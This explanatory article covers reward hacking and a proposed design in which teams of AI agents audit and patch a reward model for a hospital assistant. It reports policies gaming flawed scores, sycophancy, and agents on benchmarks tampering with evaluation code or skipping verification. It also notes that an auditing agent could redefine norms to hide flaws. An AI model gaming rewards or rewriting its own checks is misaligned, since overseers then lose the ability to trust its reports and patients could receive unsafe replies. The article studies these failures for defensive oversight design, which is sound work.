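# Using teams of AI agents to audit and correct a reward model, and the risks of delegating that oversight

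## Reward models, how they fail, and why agents might audit them

A reward model is a learned function that scores an AI system's outputs or actions. Developers use the scores to train the system, called the policy, to produce outputs that score higher. The approach spread with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which was used to train the first release of ChatGPT. Because the policy learns from the scores, mistakes in the reward model tend to become mistakes in the policy.

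A flaw here means a kind of input or output to which the reward model gives a score that its designers would reject. In 2026, Elias Malomgré and Pieter Simoens of Ghent University proposed the Alignment Flywheel, a design in which a team of cooperating AI agents would do much of the search for flaws, and their findings would lead to small repairs. The design has run only in small demonstrations, and most of the evidence on the risks of such a team comes from studies of other auditing and judging systems.

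### From preference pairs to a score

The usual raw material is a set of comparisons. People read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers then take a language model, add a small layer that outputs a single number, and adjust the whole until the numbers reproduce the human choices. The standard link between numbers and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets out in full. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a judge prefers A is

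P(A over B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the formula converts to a probability of 0.82 that a person would choose A. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the person's actual choice. If the person chose A, the loss is 0.20 and training hardly changes the scores. If the person chose B, the loss is 1.70, and training raises B's score and lowers A's.

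Only the difference between the two scores matters. Scores of 102 and 100.5 would give the same 0.82, so no particular score means "good enough". A comparison also doesn't record why the annotator made it. If an annotator picks the more complete of two answers and it is also the longer one, the data fit a preference for length as well as they fit a preference for completeness.

### What optimisation does to a flawed score

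Once the reward model is ready, developers train the policy to maximise

average score − β × KL(policy ‖ starting policy).

The second term penalizes the new policy for drifting from the old one. To compute KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, take the probability of an answer under the new policy, divide it by the probability under the old policy, and average the logarithm of that ratio over answers the new policy produces. KL is zero when the two policies behave identically, and it grows as the new policy concentrates on answers the old one rarely gave. The weight β sets how strong the penalty is.

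*Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) gives an exact solution to this objective: multiply each answer's starting probability by e^(score/β), then rescale the probabilities to sum to one. We can therefore work through an example by hand, using invented numbers. Suppose a question needs a paragraph and has three possible answers: a single line, a sound paragraph, and a padded page with an error in it. Only the paragraph is useful, but the reward model overvalues length and scores the answers 0, 2 and 4 respectively.

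| Penalty weight β | Single line | Sound paragraph | Padded page | Average score | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 60.0% | 39.0% | 1.0% | 0.82 | 0 |
| 1 | 14.9% | 71.5% | 13.6% | 1.97 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.2% | 41.2% | 57.7% | 3.13 | 2.31 |
| 0.25 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 98.7% | 3.97 | 4.49 |

Under a heavy penalty, training raises the share of useful answers from 39% to 72%, because a paragraph is more useful than a single line. As the penalty weakens, the average score keeps rising, but the share of useful answers falls almost to zero. This is reward hacking, which means raising the reward model's score without doing what its designers wanted. Someone who watched only the average score would think training was going well.

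Experiments show the same rise and fall. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) measured it by using a second, "gold" reward model instead of human judges to stand in for the true objective. As *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) restates the result, the gold score first rises roughly with the square root of the KL divergence and then declines. The fitted curve is R(d) = d(a − b log d), where d is the square root of the KL divergence and a and b depend on the reward model's size and the amount of data used to train it. The curve peaks where its derivative is zero, at log d = a/b − 1. Beyond that distance, further training against the reward model's score lowers the gold score.

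The drift penalty does not fully solve this problem. In the 2022 experiments, it let the policy reach a higher proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score there. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports partial effects in a real language model. Llama-2-7B's answers averaged 148 tokens (word fragments) before reinforcement learning, 346 after it, and 271 when the penalty was added. Overlap with reference summaries also rose slightly, from 21.4 to 23.3 on the ROUGE-L measure, so the extra length was not entirely wasted. In the paper's test of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the penalty lowered the rate from 71.8% to 57.6%, still far above the starting model's 36.2%, and reduced helpfulness by almost ten points.

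In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) attribute the pattern to compression. The reward model reduces the many things people want from an answer to a single score, so quite different behaviours end up with the same score. A valid proof and a fabricated one, for example, may score alike. Strong optimisation then moves the policy towards outputs that were rare in the reward model's training data, where the scores are based on the least evidence. If this explanation is right, more preference data would narrow the gap between the score and what people want, but would not close it.

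### The case for keeping the reward apart from the policy

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) uses recordings of an expert's behaviour, instead of comparisons, to find a reward function that would explain what the expert did. This reverses ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts with a reward function and looks for a policy that scores highly under it. The classic IRL algorithm starts with a candidate reward function, trains a policy to maximise it, compares the policy's reward with the expert's, adjusts the function in the expert's favour, and repeats. Lambert treats RLHF reward models as closely related to IRL, with the same broad problem but a very different implementation.

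Malomgré and Simoens (2026), in *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object to the middle step because, if every round requires a freshly trained policy, the final reward function depends on which behaviours those policies happened to reach. They propose fitting the score directly to expert data, with no policy in the formula. The score is high for situations like those in the data and low for counterexamples, where any exist. A separate adjustable function then turns the score into a reward, so an engineer can change how steeply the reward rises without refitting the model.

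They expect three benefits. An auditor could inspect such a reward model without running the policy that it will train. An engineer could edit it with a patch, a small correction that changes its scores in a limited region. A second developer could reuse it for another policy, whereas safety training stored in a policy's own parameters is lost when that policy is discarded, which they call "Alignment Waste". Their clearest example is direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy on the comparisons themselves and never builds a separate reward model that could be inspected or repaired. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that methods of this kind still show the familiar rise and fall, and that correcting for length did not eliminate it.

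The paper, which appeared in a conference track for speculative ideas, argues for all this without experiments. It offers only a picture of a toy three-dimensional world in which the reward model wrongly extends reward beyond its data and a repair removes the error. Malomgré and Simoens also concede a difficulty for the whole plan. Simple models that score a new case by its nearest stored examples are easy to edit locally but handle complex data badly. Deep networks, including reward models for language, handle complex data well, but an edit in one place can damage what they learned elsewhere.

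The authors also count RLHF among the methods that entangle reward and policy, but this looks overstated. In the standard recipe, developers finish the reward model before they optimise the policy, and anyone with access can examine it. The entanglement that matters comes later, because a policy trained on a flawed score keeps the behaviour it learned after someone corrects the score, at least until the next training run. *The Alignment Flywheel* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2026) addresses this by placing the scoring model between the policy's proposal and its execution. A correction there takes effect at once because the system can block the proposal. The evidence so far is two small demonstrations, one with a learned model of safe and unsafe space and one with a stand-in for a clinical assistant.

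### Exploits that inspection alone would miss

Separation has a drawback that is easy to overlook in the argument for it. Some flaws matter only because optimisation pushes the policy towards them. In the worked example, the padded page made up 1% of the starting policy's answers, so an auditor who drew 50 answers at random would have a 60% chance of seeing none. After optimisation with the weakest penalty, nearly every answer was a padded page, because the policy had shifted towards answers that the unchanged reward model scored wrongly.

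A reward model that developers build without a policy still needs testing with one. Beigi and colleagues froze a reward model and trained a language model to find outputs that it overscored. The attack succeeded, which shows that reward hacking does not require the reward and policy to change together, and that removing the IRL loop would not by itself remove the exploits. It also shows that developers can keep a reward model separate from the policy and still test it by optimising against it, since a frozen, separate model is convenient to attack. Malomgré and Simoens allow for such tests and include attackers trained by reinforcement learning among their suggested methods. Examining a reward model on its own cannot certify it for every policy, because a more capable policy may reach outputs that no earlier one produced.

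Evidence from a neighbouring field suggests that optimisation makes exploits more common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with tools, where a model could take shortcuts such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that evaluates it. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, reports that among these models, DeepSeek-V3 had an exploit rate of 0.6%, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a variant trained with reinforcement learning, had a rate of 13.9%. This is one pair of models, and the tasks used programmed checks instead of a learned reward model, so the size of the gap should not be assumed to apply to reward models.

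### A judge, a scoring team and an auditing team

Writers on this subject use "multi-agent" for arrangements that have little in common. In the simplest, a single judge produces the score, either a reward model or a language model instructed to grade. If that judge rewards length too much, no other part of the system will detect the error.

One can also split the scoring itself among several evaluators. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Collaborative Reward Design for Enhancing Reasoning in Reinforcement Learning*, built a collaborative reward model (CRM) of this kind. It has four specialist roles. A data optimiser penalises redundant reasoning, a quality assessor grades accuracy and coherence, a data synthesiser adds altered examples, and a data analyser watches the statistics of the reward for signs of collapse. The components reach the policy as a weighted sum:

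reward = α × accuracy + β × similarity to a reference answer + γ × format + δ × orderly steps − η × repetition.

An aggregator then combines this sum with other signals, such as agreement among the agents, into one number. (The β here is a weight in the sum and is unrelated to the drift penalty.) Several of the components are ordinary programs, such as one that checks symbolically whether two mathematical expressions are equal.

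Separate component scores let a developer see which component produced a high total. But the policy still trains on their weighted sum, which can be hacked like any other score. Suppose all the weights are 1. A wrong answer that earns 1 for format, 1 for tidy steps and 0.9 for similarity to the reference wording scores 2.9. A correct but terse answer that earns 1 for accuracy, 0.6 for similarity and nothing for format or steps scores 1.6. Better weights would fix this case, but someone has to find it first, and no member of the CRM team is assigned to look for cases where the total is wrong.

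Yang and colleagues' results do not settle whether the extra evaluators help. They trained one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, with about 494 million parameters. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, rose from 0.08% to between roughly 20% and 30%, depending on the version. The near-zero starting score is probably due more to wrongly formatted answers than to poor arithmetic, so part of the gain may simply come from learning the format. Scores for conversation barely moved. The results table lacks the comparison one would want, a conventional single reward model, and some figures in the paper's discussion contradict the table. For example, the GSM8K score for the four-agent ranking version is 27.60% in the discussion but 29.87% in the table.

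An auditing team examines a reward model without helping to score answers. Its members are auditing agents, AI systems that use tools and act over several steps to search another system for flaws. They take the reward model as given, whether it is a single network or a committee like CRM, and produce a list of confirmed flaws and proposed patches. Evidence that several evaluators score answers better than one therefore does not show whether a team of auditors would discover what those evaluators get wrong.

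### Why people cannot do all the checking

Human judgment is scarce, so developers train a reward model instead of asking a person to grade every output. Auditing the reward model by hand runs into the same scarcity. If a flaw affects one answer in 10,000, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 randomly drawn answers to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. At two minutes each, that would take 1,000 hours, assuming the reviewers recognise the flaw on sight. Repairing the flaw changes the scores, so reviewers have to repeat some of the reading. The policy's outputs also shift during training, so the old sample stops being representative.

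Agents can read far more than people can, and they can target their search instead of sampling at random. Using them this way is a form of delegated oversight, in which AI agents make checks or decisions that people would otherwise make. In their ideas paper, Malomgré and Simoens propose that agents do the routine discovery, group similar findings and prepare patches, while people set the norms, thresholds and escalation rules and decide whether to approve each release. A person, an agent or a mixture can fill any role, so the degree of delegation ranges from people making all the corrections to an agent applying the fixes itself.

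Using agents saves human attention but makes the audit depend on the agents' judgment, and the agents are trained models too. Wang and colleagues observe that when AI judges replace human annotators, the reward signal inherits the judges' blind spots. An auditing team drawn from similar models may have the same blind spots. If all the agents misjudge the same kind of case, having them read 30,000 answers would leave the reward model's flaw uncorrected.

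## Setting up the audit team

Before agents can look for flaws, someone has to decide what counts as one. The Alignment Flywheel does this with a norm specification, a written list of rules, each with a severity and a test for whether a case breaks it. In Malomgré and Simoens's example of the design, the policy is a hospital assistant that drafts replies to patients' messages. With each reply, it proposes whether to send the reply directly, have a nurse or clinician review it first, or escalate the case urgently. A separate model, the Safety Oracle, replaces the reward model and scores how safe the proposal is. In their demonstration, the Safety Oracle uses hand-written scoring rules instead of a trained model.

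### Norms and the first coverage check

The patient-message demonstration has four norms. Medication advice needs a clinician's review, signs of urgency need escalation, and replies about laboratory results need context. The fourth norm forbids phrases that suggest changing a medicine, such as "stop taking", unless the evidence supports the change. Some norms are keyword tests, while others compare several fields, such as the proposed route and the minimum route for that kind of case.

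Programs can run such tests on thousands of cases, but a keyword test checks only the wording. When the evidence is weak, the fourth norm flags "you could stop taking warfarin". It also flags "do not stop taking warfarin", which may be the right advice, and it misses "leave out the warfarin for a few days" unless someone has listed that phrase too.

People don't have to write every norm by hand. In their ideas paper, Malomgré and Simoens start with constraints that people define and use them to filter the expert data before training. They propose deriving further constraints by translating written policies into rules or inferring rules from what the experts did. Inferring rules saves labour, but rules inferred from past records will have the same gaps as the records.

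The next step is a coverage audit, which checks that the reward model has captured its training data well. The team can also run counterfactual checks, changing one detail of a case to see how the score changes. A hospital would also have to check whether the data cover the domain, because a model can closely fit thousands of adult cases even if its training data include no children. The hospital could list the kinds of case it expects, by type of question, quality of evidence and urgency, and count the training examples of each kind. Kinds with no examples are natural first targets for the search.

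### Who may write, approve and release

The design specifies who produces each kind of record. A governance authority writes the norms, the verification team records confirmed breaches, the refinement team prepares patches, and a release manager keeps the history of releases and rollbacks. Patches are distributed in batches, and a batch may go live only if it has a valid signature, has regression-test results, and builds on a version that the deployed systems are allowed to upgrade from.

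These permissions matter because an agent that could rewrite the norms could hide a flaw by redefining it. The published software leaves some room for this, because corrections come from the refinement team and one of the five correction types is a norm update. None of the demonstrations uses that type, but a hospital adopting the design would want every norm change to go back to the authority that wrote the norms. The signature also needs work. In the paper's sample batch, the signature field contains only "regression-verified", which shows that a test passed but not who approved the change.

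Software can enforce this kind of division. *LogAct* (Balakrishnan, Bharambe and colleagues, 2026) describes a system from Meta for controlling what agents do. Every entry in its log has a type, and each component may read or append only certain types. A component that votes on proposed actions can read the proposals and append votes but cannot append the final decision. Only administrators can append entries that change policy. The same scheme would let a red-team agent submit a suspicion but not confirm it.

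### The five roles

Each role in the Flywheel repeats the same cycle of reading the relevant records, interpreting them in light of the role's goal, choosing a method, and writing down the result.

| Role | Reads | Decides | Writes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red team | Norms, current version, earlier attacks that found no breach | Where and how to attack | Candidate flaws |
| Blue team | Live decisions, red-team and verification logs | Which areas need more checking, whether to pause a release | Coverage maps, monitoring reports |
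| Verification | Candidate flaws and the relevant norms | Whether a case breaks a norm | Verdicts and confirmed breaches |
| Triage | Candidates and confirmed breaches | What comes first, which breaches belong together | Priorities and repair jobs |
| Refinement | Repair jobs, earlier patches, regression tests | What to change and where | Batches of patches with test results |

Suppose a patient writes that a new medicine is making her dizzy, and the assistant drafts a reassuring reply with no clinical review. A red-team agent can vary this case by making the symptom worse or removing evidence from the chart. If the reward model confidently scores a variant as safe but the agent still suspects a violation, the agent submits the variant as a candidate flaw. A verification agent then checks the variant against the norms on medication and urgency, and passes it to a person if a norm requires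 judgment that no program can supply.

Before verification, triage orders the candidates so that the most serious suspicions get checked first. After verification, it groups similar breaches so that, for example, forty replies that play down urgent symptoms can reach the refinement team as a single repair job.

The blue team watches the live assistant and the other auditors. For example, it might notice that messages about dizziness are becoming common but the auditors have examined few of them. In an emergency, it can put the live system into a restricted mode before a repair is ready, as long as it logs the action for later review.

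### One shared record and two queues

The agents coordinate through a shared record rather than by messaging one another. They can add entries to the record but cannot remove any. Each entry links back to any entry it was derived from, so a verdict links to its candidate flaw and a batch of patches links to the breaches that prompted it. To see why the assistant blocked a reply, a reviewer can follow the links back to the original case and the norm it broke. The agents keep all essential information in the record, so if one crashes, another can continue its work.

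Two queues hold references to entries that need attention. The verification queue collects suspected breaches from the red team and uncertain cases from the live system. The refinement queue holds only repair jobs based on confirmed breaches. Automated attackers can report suspected breaches far faster than anyone can repair flaws, so the verification queue keeps unconfirmed ones from flooding the refinement queue.

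The arrangement resembles the blackboard systems of the 1980s, in which specialist programs solved a problem by reading and changing a common store while a control unit chose which program acted next. Han and Zhang (2025), in *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture*, rebuilt the idea with language models. Their system averaged 81.7% accuracy on six question-answering benchmarks, compared with 80.6% for the best of three systems with fixed patterns of discussion between agents and 80.1% for a single model reasoning step by step. It also used the second-fewest tokens of the multi-agent systems on a mathematics benchmark. The models are now old, and a lead of about one point is a weak reason to choose a blackboard for accuracy.

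Traceability is a better reason to avoid direct messages. Agents may reword a claim before passing it on, and *From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that this rewording makes an error hard to trace to its source. Direct messages also let errors spread. In the paper's experiments, one false claim had spread to an average of between 82% and 100% of the agents by the final round, depending on the shape of the network.

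An audit record also has to keep material that an ordinary blackboard would discard. Han and Zhang's system includes a "cleaner" agent that saves tokens by deleting messages it finds useless or redundant. In an audit, a suspicion that looks useless today may turn out to be right after the next update. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes a stricter ledger, in which a single supervising agent writes exactly one entry for each decision and gives a reason for every refusal. This history is easier to follow than one with many writers, but every finding has to go through that one agent.

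### Four signals and a decision rule

When the assistant proposes a reply, the enforcement software retrieves four signals. The score is the reward model's estimate of how safe the reply is. Prediction uncertainty measures how uncertain that score is, and developers might estimate it from disagreement among several models or from how little training data resembles the case. Audit coverage uncertainty measures how poorly the auditors have checked this class of case, regardless of the reward model's confidence. The version identifies the exact state of the model and its patches, so that engineers can link a new error to a particular update.

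The reward model supplies the first two signals, and the audit team supplies the third. These signals can disagree sharply. For example, a reward model trained on many dizziness cases may score a new one confidently even though no auditor has tested that class. The model's supplier also sets the initial threshold for acceptable prediction uncertainty, and a lax threshold would let more of the model's scores count as confident. The audit team can tighten the threshold in a later batch.

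Under the basic rule, the software checks both uncertainties first. If either reaches its threshold, the software holds the reply back and adds the case to the verification queue. Otherwise, it uses the score to classify the reply as safe or unsafe. The values below are invented. Scores range from 0 to 1, and those under 0.50 count as unsafe. The thresholds are 0.30 for prediction uncertainty and 0.60 for audit coverage uncertainty.

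| Draft reply | Score | Prediction uncertainty | Audit coverage uncertainty | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirms an appointment | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.15 | Allow |
| Tells a patient to double a dose | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.20 | Block |
| Comments on a rare drug combination | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.20 | Escalate |
| Reassures the dizzy patient | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.85 | Escalate |

The reply to the dizzy patient has a high score with high confidence, but it still goes to review because the auditors have barely checked such cases. Once they have covered that class, the same reply with the same score would go straight to the patient. The definition of "covered" therefore strongly affects which replies skip review.

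In the clinical demonstration, audit coverage uncertainty is either 0.85 for an unaudited class or 0.15 for an audited one. The paper traces a single synthetic case about stopping warfarin, after which the refinement team marks all routine medication questions with conflicting evidence as audited. The same batch requires clinician review for such questions, which limits the danger. But one case is weak evidence about a whole class, and the role that repaired the flaw also declared the class covered. It would be sounder to base coverage on the number of cases that other agents or people had checked.

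The demonstration also relaxes the basic rule by escalating for poor coverage only when the evidence is insufficient or conflicting and the score is below 0.85. This spares reviewers many routine cases, but it would let through the reply to the dizzy patient, which scored 0.90.

The full design has a fourth action, requesting a revised draft from the policy. When the scoring model does not respond in time, high-risk actions stop, but lower-risk ones may go ahead if the software logs them for later review. During training there is no patient waiting for a reply, and Malomgré and Simoens propose using the uncertainty signals to choose which of the situations the policy encounters should go to verification.

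### Confident scores that are wrong

The decision rule does not stop an unsafe reply if the reward model confidently scores it as safe and the auditors have already marked its class as covered. This makes confidently safe scores valuable to audit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the assistant drafts 10,000 replies a week. The reward model is uncertain about 1,000 of them, including 200 that are unsafe, and the rule holds back all 1,000. The reward model confidently scores another 8,000 as safe, but 80 of those are unsafe and all 80 reach patients.

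A reviewer who read 100 of the uncertain drafts would find about 20 unsafe ones, all of which would have been reviewed before going out anyway. Reading 100 of the drafts confidently scored as safe would turn up about one. That one matters more because it reveals a kind of error that the rule was letting through, but finding such errors by reading drafts at random is slow. The red team therefore looks for reasons to doubt a confident score before submitting the case.

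To order the queue, triage can use what Malomgré and Simoens call "dangerous certainty":

dangerous certainty = uncertainty threshold − prediction uncertainty.

With a threshold of 0.30, a safe score with an uncertainty of 0.05 gets a priority of 0.25, while one with an uncertainty of 0.28 gets only 0.02. Used alone, the formula can rank cases in the wrong order when thresholds differ. The clinical demonstration sets the threshold at 0.50 for routine cases and at 0.20 for urgent ones, which call for more caution. At an uncertainty of 0.15, a routine case would get a priority of 0.35 and an urgent one 0.05, the reverse of what a hospital would want. The design also allows triage to weigh severity and urgency, and the demonstration ranks cases by type of failure, with missed urgency first.

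### Turning coverage gaps into targets

The blue team guides the red team's search by comparing what the live system encounters, what the auditors have tested, and how serious a mistake would be. If the red team searched at random, it would spend much of its effort on cases that others had already checked.

In one month, for example, the assistant might handle 5,000 appointment questions, of which auditors have checked 200, and 400 questions about side effects where the chart is incomplete, of which they have checked three. The blue team posts the side-effect questions to the shared record as a gap and notes that they fall under a high-severity norm. When a red-team agent next reads the record, it finds the gap and chooses a method, perhaps rewriting the patients' messages to make the symptoms more urgent while keeping the draft replies the same. The blue team then uses the verdicts in its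 next coverage map.

The blue team can also track the rate at which each attack method finds distinct, confirmed breaches. A falling rate may mean that few flaws remain in that area, or that the method cannot find the ones that do. Trying another method can help to tell which, as can having a person supply a new starting case for the red team to vary. Neither helps with distinctions missing from the coverage map. For example, if the map does not separate replies to children from replies to adults, the blue team will not see that nobody has tested the replies to children.

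### Flaws that no norm describes

An incomplete norm specification creates a similar problem in verification. Suppose a draft reply mentions another patient's appointment, which none of the four norms in the demonstration forbids. A red-team agent may suspect that something is wrong and submit the draft, but verification will show that it breaks no norm.

The design records such a case as a "defended trace", meaning an attack that failed, so that the red team does not waste time finding it again. The red team reads these traces when it chooses its next targets, so it can end up looking elsewhere even when its suspicion was correct. The coverage map will not reveal the mistake, because it measures how well the auditors have tested the existing norms.

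A separate verdict would help with cases that no norm addresses, especially if those cases went to the people who write the norms. Because the append-only record keeps every rejected candidate, verification can test the old candidates again after the hospital adds a privacy norm.

### When one agent's error spreads

If a verification agent wrongly clears a case, every other agent can read the mistake. The red team may avoid similar cases, and the blue team may count them as checked. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agent memory, reports that corrupted content spreads more readily in systems with shared memory than in systems where each agent has its own. *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026) found that groups of agents were most prone to false collective memories on ambiguous and specialised subjects, which include much of clinical auditing.

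Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark and Diagnostic Study of Epistemic Admission in Shared Agent Memory*, measured the effect in teams that were not auditing anything. Six agents wrote to a shared memory about fictional events, and a separate model then answered questions using only that memory. When no other entry contradicted a false one, the model repeated it in 97% to 99% of trials, and this held for all four model families tested, including Claude Opus 5. These figures are closer to a worst case than to a forecast for auditing, because an auditor can usually check the original case and this model could not.

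The model did considerably better when a true entry appeared beside the false one, giving only the false answer in 15% of trials and both answers in another 29%. With three or more false entries beside a single true one, it gave only the false answer in 42% of trials. In an append-only record, a correction is one more entry beside the mistake, so the agents should read a current view of the record in which software has marked overturned entries as withdrawn.

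Bias can also spread between agents through stored answers. In *Memory Contagion*, Liu (2026) stored answers chosen by an evaluator that favoured length, then gave them to a second agent whose own evaluator had no such bias. With one older DeepSeek model, the stored answers measurably shifted the second agent's behaviour. A newer DeepSeek model and Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no shift, and a bias towards authoritative-sounding phrases did not spread in any of 15 controlled runs. The study is small, with only six test tasks in its model comparison, but it suggests that the danger depends heavily on the model and the kind of bias.

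A team can also screen entries before admitting them. The most effective practical rule in Li and colleagues' tests admitted only claims from authoritative types of source. It cut the repetition of false claims to 6–9%, from 32–47% when every entry was admitted. But when a reworded copy of a false claim carried an authoritative label, the model repeated the claim 70% of the time. Rules that discounted repeated sources stopped exact copies but let most reworded ones through, and overall they rejected a larger share of true claims than of false ones.

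The Flywheel's links between entries could help expose copies, because they show when two findings have the same origin. But the links have to be complete, and agents may not report what they drew on. In Li and colleagues' tests, the Qwen agents never declared that an entry depended on shared memory. The researchers also tested a rule that used complete information about which sources were copies. It rejected every copied claim, true or false, but still admitted a false claim in 95% of the scenarios where a second source had independently stated the same falsehood.

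## Searching for flaws by proposing and testing them

A red team needs a way to find new candidate flaws, because a list of known biases covers only what people have already thought of. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to propose biases in plain words and test each one on pairs of answers that differ in that one feature. Their system is a fixed sequence of model calls, not a team of agents with a shared record, but a red-team agent could run it as one of its methods.

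### From scored answers to a candidate flaw

The search works on one topic at a time, such as questions about the assistant's political opinions. Wang and colleagues wrote 20 topics by hand and generated user prompts for each. Six language models answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers. Another model then reads several answers to the same prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that distinguish the high-scoring ones. The researchers reverse the scores before showing them, so this model looks for what is wrong with the answers that the reward model scored highly, which steers its proposals towards features that people would dislike.

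To test a proposal, a rewriter model edits an ordinary answer as little as possible so that it has the feature, while keeping its length, style and tone about the same. The original and the edited version form a counterfactual pair. A batch of pairs gives two numbers:

R = average of (score with the feature − score without it)

J = share of pairs in which an LLM judge prefers the answer with the feature.

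The large language model (LLM) judge is Claude Sonnet 4.5. The search looks for features that the reward model favours (R above zero) and the judge does not (J below one half). R alone would not identify flaws, because a good reward model also gives higher scores to useful features.

The search starts with 64 candidates. After testing them, it drops some with the lowest R and some with the highest J. From the rest it keeps 16, giving priority to those on the Pareto frontier, where no other candidate has both a higher R and a lower J. A language model then writes four variations of each, using its past results, and the next round tests the new candidates alongside the old ones. Five rounds cover 320 candidates and leave ten. The search then tests these ten on new prompts with three rewriters from different companies. Finally, a person removes duplicates and any features that people would not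 mind.

### One candidate worked through the test

*Alignment Tampering* (2026) reports data for testing one hypothesis, that a reward model favours answers containing the keyword "AI". For each of 1,000 prompts not used to train the reward model, GPT-4.1-mini wrote one answer with the keyword and one without. The answers with the keyword scored 5.84 on average, compared with 5.23 for those without, and scored higher in 76.9% of the pairs.

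If the keyword made no difference, each pair would be a coin toss, and we would expect 500 wins with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 15.8. The result is 17 standard deviations higher, and the probability of getting it by chance is below 10^−60.

With only 32 pairs, the number of prompts in most of Wang and colleagues' search rounds, a similar win rate would mean 25 wins. The probability of at least 25 wins by luck (the p-value) is 0.00105, which is strong evidence for a hypothesis chosen in advance. But a search tests many hypotheses, so the Bonferroni correction multiplies the p-value by the number of tests. For 320 candidates, 0.00105 × 320 = 0.34, so a result this good could easily be luck. The result from 1,000 pairs would remain significant by a wide margin after the same correction.

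Fresh data make the correction much smaller, because only the candidates that reach the new test count towards it. Wang and colleagues took 17 candidates to their final test, so 25 wins in 32 fresh pairs would have a corrected p-value of 0.018, still above their limit of 0.01. To guard against one rewriter's mistakes, they also calculated a p-value for each of the three rewriters, took the middle one, doubled it, and then multiplied by 17. To pass, a candidate therefore needs a p-value below about 0.0003 from at least two rewriters.

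A tiny effect can pass such a test if there are enough pairs, so the size of the score gap matters too. In the keyword example, the gap is 0.61, which the Bradley-Terry formula converts to a 65% chance that a person would prefer the answer with the keyword. That gap would be reasonable if those answers were better, but several outside reward models preferred the answers without the keyword more often, which suggests that the preference is a flaw.

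### Flaws in a leading reward model

Wang and colleagues searched for flaws in Skywork-V2-8B, an open model that was then first on RewardBench 2, a public ranking of reward models. The 17 candidates came from 7 of the 20 topics, and ten passed the final test for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows five of the ten, with the range across the three rewriters.

| Feature | Topic | Change in score | Judge prefers it |
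|---|---|---|---|
| Triple spaces between words | Political opinions | +1.00 to +1.27 | 2% |
| Unsourced quotation from an official or agency | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's consciousness | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% |
| Common mistakes that get people caught | Unethical requests | +0.12 to +1.87 | 21–57% |
| Suggestion to see a mental health professional if distressed | Conspiracy theories | +2.46 to +3.20 | 17–26% |

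The unsourced quotations found by the search were a special case of a broader flaw, which the researchers identified themselves. They wrote a more general description by hand, asking for specific but invented details about the made-up event. Adding such details raised the score by 2.52 on average, but the judge preferred the result in only 15.6% of pairs.

The advice to seek help is harder to classify. In one edited pair, the assistant refuses to discuss chemtrails and then suggests seeing a mental health professional, which many users would find insulting, but the same suggestion might be good advice in another conversation. A norm specification would have to define which cases count as flaws, because the judge's preferences alone can't determine that.

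The effect of triple spaces depended heavily on the topic. In a further test with 240 cases per topic, they raised the score by 2.37 for conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 for workplace emails. The average over all 20 topics was only 0.07, so an auditor who tested a mixture of topics would probably have concluded that spacing hardly matters. Similarly, lists had an effect of 0.02 on a broad mixture of prompts but 2.30 on requests for how-to guides. A blue team therefore has good reason to track coverage by topic.

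These flaws may never affect training. None of the sampled answers to political questions had triple spaces, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a policy might never produce text that unusual. But a developer can remove a known flaw without waiting to find out whether it affects training.

### What the extra rounds add

One of the sampled answers contained a spelling mistake, so an early candidate was "minor spelling or typographical errors", which lowered the score by 0.40. A variation about repeated words lowered it by 0.76. The next candidate, "extra spacing between words", raised it by 0.91 and led the search to triple spaces. A stricter filter would have dropped this line of candidates at the start.

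To see whether refinement helps in general, Wang and colleagues compared it with best-of-N search, which writes all the candidates at once and keeps the best. Each method tested 320 candidates. The researchers measured success by adding up the R values of the validated flaws, with a discount for flaws that resemble a stronger one:

total = sum of R × (1 − similarity to the most similar stronger flaw).

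If two flaws have R values of 2.0 and 1.5 and a similarity of 0.9, the second adds only 0.15, for a total of 2.15. On this measure, five rounds with four variations per survivor did best, three rounds with eight came next, and best-of-N came last. Each method had only one run, and only six topics produced any validated flaws, so the ranking is tentative.

They also planted biases to see whether the search would find them. They made two copies of one reward model's scores, adding a bonus in one copy and a penalty in the other whenever an answer had a chosen feature. The features were an opening such as "Sure", section headers, and lists. Random noise represented everything else that affects a score. The proposing model often named the planted feature even when the noise was much larger than the bonus, but it did worse when the feature was very rare or very common among the answers.

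This test covered only the initial proposals, with ten trials per condition. It supports Wang and colleagues' claim that they probably missed no obvious and pervasive bias. It provides little evidence about rare biases, which the search can find only if a variation happens to expose them, as one did with the triple spaces.

### Searching the judges

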